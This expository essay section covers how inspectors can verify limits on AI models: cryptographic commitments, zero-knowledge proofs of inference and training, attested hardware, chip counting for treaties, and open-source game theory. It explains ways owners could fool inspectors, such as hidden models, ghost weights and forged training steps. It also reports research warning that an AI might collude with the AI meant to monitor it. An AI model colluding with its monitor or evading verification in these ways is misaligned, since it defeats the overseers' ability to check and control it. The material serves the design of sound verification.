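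## Can an inspector trust a limit, and can it be shown without handing over the weights?

A limit on a network applies to one set of weights or one architecture, but people usually worry about a product, a company or a government. Before relying on the limit, they need to know that the inspected file is complete, that it is the model in use, and that its owner has no stronger model elsewhere. The owner may also refuse to hand over the weights, since anyone who has them can copy the model.

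### What one file reveals about its owner

Suppose a company gives an inspector a network with 1 billion 16-bit parameters. The file takes up 2 gigabytes, so the network cannot have memorised 20 gigabytes of random encryption keys. But the company's product may include more than this file. It could load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the network behaves. A 50-megabyte adapter would raise the storage limit by only 2.5%, but it could have a much larger effect on skills. Morris and colleagues improved a network's skills with an update of only 26 bytes. The product could also pass difficult questions to a model with 400 billion parameters, or search a 1-terabyte document store, which could hold 50 copies of the keys. The product could then output every key, even though the limit on the file would still be correct.

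Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users cannot currently check whether a reply came from the model the developer names. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists common ways for a provider to cheat, such as serving a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, changing the hidden instructions or returning an old answer to a similar question. These cheats save the provider money. An owner who wants its model to seem weak would instead show the inspector a small model and use a large one.

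Even if every reply comes from the inspected file, the company may keep a stronger model for internal use, and inspecting that file could not reveal it.

### How much access each limit needs

Some limits require much less access than others:

| Limit | What the inspector needs | If some weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Total storage | File size | Holds if the size of the secret part is known |
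| Serial depth and operations per token | Layer shapes and the program that runs them | Holds if the shapes of all layers are known |
| Proof that an output never occurs | All weights and the program | Generally fails |
| No sign of a skill inside the network | All weights, and activations on many inputs | Fails |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | All weights, and computers to train them | The inspector cannot test it |
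| Training compute | Training records | Holds if the records cover the whole model |
| Facts absent from the training data | Training records, including the data | Holds if the records cover the whole model |

An inspector who has all the weights can run the network to compute its activations. A company could instead supply only the activations, which are enough to train a probe, but the inspector would have to trust that they came from the right network.

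Suppose a company shows an inspector 95% of a network with 7 billion parameters and keeps the rest secret. If the inspector can verify that the secret part has 350 million 16-bit parameters, that part adds at most 0.7 gigabytes to the storage limit, and the limit for the whole network is still 14 gigabytes. Their values don't matter, because the limit already allows for every possible value.

An interpretability finding does depend on the values. The secret part is almost three times the size of GPT-2 Small, so it could contain a complete language model. It could also reverse what the visible part does. If the visible layers compute a score that is never positive for some forbidden output, a secret last layer that multiplies by −1 makes the score never negative. Evidence that something is present is more reliable, because a fact that a probe finds in the visible activations is there whatever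 the rest of the network does with it.

An inspector can't rule out a secret skill by looking at a random sample of the weights. If the skill occupied 0.1% of the file, a sample of 3,000 small blocks would include part of it 95% of the time, but the inspector would see only ordinary-looking numbers.

For serial depth, the inspector must see the whole program, because a few lines of code can loop the layers.

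### Committing to secret weights

An owner can prevent later substitutions by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. To build a Merkle tree, one common kind, the owner cuts the file into blocks and applies a hash function, such as SHA-256, to each one. The owner then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until only one value, the root, is left. Changing any weight changes the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same root. Adding a random number to each block before hashing prevents outsiders from testing guesses about its contents.

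The owner can later reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the committed file. For a 14-gigabyte file split into 16-kilobyte blocks, the proof requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A commitment does not show that the file contains a working model or that the company uses it, so the owner has to prove both separately.

### Proving a statement about secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that committed weights produced a certain reply, an owner can proceed as follows:

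1. Write the network's calculation as a list of equations in whole numbers, with the weights and all intermediate results as unknowns.
2. Commit to the intermediate results as well as the weights.
3. Answer random challenges, each of which combines a huge number of equations into one. If any of the original equations is false, the combined one is almost certainly false too.
4. Mask the answers with random numbers, so that they reveal nothing about individual weights.

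The third step resembles the earlier check of a matrix product with a random vector.

Most of these systems make the architecture public, so the inspector can calculate the storage limit and the serial depth. The proof shows that the reply came from a network of that shape. Song's design is meant to hide the depth and width and reveal only upper bounds on size, which are enough to calculate the storage limit. The current version does not fully achieve this, because its settings for ordinary (non-expert) models determine their approximate dimensions.

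A proof of a model's size shows only that the model is no larger than declared. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a provider could fill a large declared architecture with "ghost weights", for example in layers that pass their input on unchanged. The provider then answers questions with a much smaller model and still produces valid proofs for the large one. This is a serious problem for a customer who pays for a large model, but an upper bound based on the declared size still holds, because the real model is smaller.

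Rounding a model's weights can make an upper bound too low. These proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the owner usually proves statements about a converted copy. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted a 32-billion-parameter model that normally uses 16-bit numbers into one with 8-bit weights. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. However, the copy's storage limit is 32 gigabytes and the original's is 64, so an inspector who used the copy's limit would set the bound too low for a company that still ran the original.

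### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A few years ago, proofs of this kind were practical only for small models. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system now handles a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them per token. The proof hides the weights and is 18.8 megabytes. By default, it checks only one token of a reply.

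Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a model's score on a test instead. The owner first commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the owner cannot tune the model to them. The main systems compare as follows:

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass through the network | Under 15 minutes |
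| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The score on text chosen by an auditor | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply, without full secrecy | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | By default, one token of a reply | 71–93 times as long as ordinary processing of the prompt |

Checking only a sample of the calculation takes much less compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares such a method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds, while the sampling method committed to its record of the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. However, the sampled proof contains some of the model's weights.

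Song's system also checks samples but hides the weights. By default, it tolerates violations in just under half of the computation or just under half of the generated tokens. Song chose these settings to catch a provider using a cheaper model to save money, which usually affects the whole reply. These settings are too loose for an upper bound, because a stronger model could write the difficult parts of every answer. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many samples.

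These proofs establish what happened on particular inputs. A zero-knowledge proof that a model scored 5% on a test shows only that it failed that test. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader scheme, ZkAudit, in which the owner commits to the weights and training data and auditors can request the result of any function they choose. In principle, that function could be a verifier from the earlier section, which would prove that a secret network never produces a given output. But verifiers cannot handle large language models even when the weights are public.

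Proving the outcome of a fine-tuning attempt is also slow. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA, a system for proving the training of adapters, takes about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models would take about 29 days to prove.

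### Attested hardware

It takes less computation to run the inspection inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can then check that a genuine chip ran that program.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions and code, and neither can see what the other has supplied. The protected area runs the test and publishes a signed result. The prototype worked with Llama 3.1. The same arrangement could count parameters, train probes or attempt fine-tuning and reveal only the outcome, which makes it the most practical way to check a limit when the check requires all the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that this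 protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its keys and its defences against attacks that read secrets from power use or timing. The protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips also does not yet support work spread over several chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although Nvidia has suggested adding this in its next generation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that a trusted report from a single chip may not give an auditor enough information about a training run that uses many chips.

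### Proving how a model was trained

A limit based on training compute needs a trustworthy record of the run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that creates one while the model trains. At each step, the system hashes the training text and a compressed summary of the weights before and after the update. It signs these hashes and links them to the previous record, so nobody can insert or delete a step later without breaking the chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

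The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or copy its code. Random replay also works best against widespread cheating. If the system repeats 1% of the steps, it will almost certainly catch a trainer who forged 1,000 of them, but it has only a 1% chance of catching one who forged a single step. A single forged step might be enough to swap in weights from a longer run elsewhere. The record stores the summaries only as hashes, which don't show whether a change was large or small.

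Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the trainer's computer, but proving every training step is far too expensive. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes per step for a small image classifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that such methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

Their own proposal, from June 2026, would prove only selected training steps. The trainer first commits to the architecture, the data and the initial weights. During the run, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while the auditor's device records hashes of the traffic between computers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the trainer recalculates them and proves that the results match both sets of hashes. The traffic records make it harder to fabricate a training run.

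Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has measured these costs in a complete system. The design also does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. This is a large gap, since many recent models use a mixture-of-experts architecture or reinforcement learning.

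A perfect record of one training run could show that the model was trained with little compute, but not whether its owner had trained another model elsewhere.

### Agreements between states

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why governments may need such evidence. A state may be unwilling to restrict its own AI development if it cannot be sure that its rivals are doing the same, because acting alone could put it at a disadvantage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare this with arms control. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system.

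The proposals mostly limit computing power because capabilities are hard to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three goals: finding a country's AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that model test results are genuine. It says an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case for dangerous development, but it uses pretraining compute thresholds as a proxy because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to discuss that requirement properly.

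Unlike inspecting models, counting chips can limit everything a country trains, including undisclosed models. If inspectors have accounted for all but 1,000 chips, and each performs at most 10^15 operations per second, those chips can perform no more than about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. If the count is right, this is a proved limit on any secret training run. The limit is three times the European Union's threshold, so even a small error in the count matters.

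Such a limit would not establish what the secret model could do, and it would not prevent a state from stealing or downloading a stronger model that someone else trained.

### Agents that read each other's code

Some theorists have asked how programs could trust one another if each could read the other's code. They usually study the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two programs that play it. CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

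In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a more realistic version, DupocBot, which searches only for proofs up to a certain length and defects if it finds none. If the limit is large enough, two DupocBots also cooperate, and no opponent can exploit a DupocBot.

Trust in these games depends on a proof of what the other program will do in one situation, which is a much narrower claim than a limit on its abilities. A program that could defect in other games would still be a safe partner in this one. But the proof must cover the program that actually plays, so the problems of identity and completeness are the same as for an inspector.

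Current language models can do something similar with short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs to play for them and adapted to their opponents' code. The best model scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. A weights file is much harder to read than a short program. A network with 7 billion parameters could not fit its opponent's weights into its prompt, and if it used tools to analyse them, it would face all the difficulties that human inspectors do.

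Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency, where each program receives only some information about its opponent. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this as a danger because an AI system might collude with another AI that is supposed to monitor it. They therefore suggest that developers control how much AI agents can learn about each other. Information that lets a human inspector trust a model could also help other models coordinate with it.

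### What disclosure gives away

Companies have good reasons to resist inspection. A rival who obtained the weights would have the whole model, and an attacker could use them to find prompts that defeat its safeguards or to train the safeguards away. Proofs can also leak information about a model. Solberg's system does not fully hide the numbers it uses, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Song points out a subtler leak. If rounding sometimes prevents a system from producing a proof, the failures reveal something about the model's hidden calculations.

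Proper zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware largely answer the objection about secrets, though the proofs require extra computation and the hardware has to be trusted. Neither answers the objection about weaknesses, because the limit itself can be useful to an enemy. A bank that proves its fraud-detection network never flags a certain pattern of payments shows thieves how to avoid detection, whereas proving that the network takes up less than 2 gigabytes would tell them almost nothing. The same problem arises for a state that proves its defensive systems lack some skill.

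A developer can reduce the risk by making a vaguer claim or showing the result only to a trusted inspector. For example, a developer that wants to keep its parameter count secret could prove only that its model has fewer than a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters could store less than 2 terabytes, but that limit may be far too high to reassure anyone.
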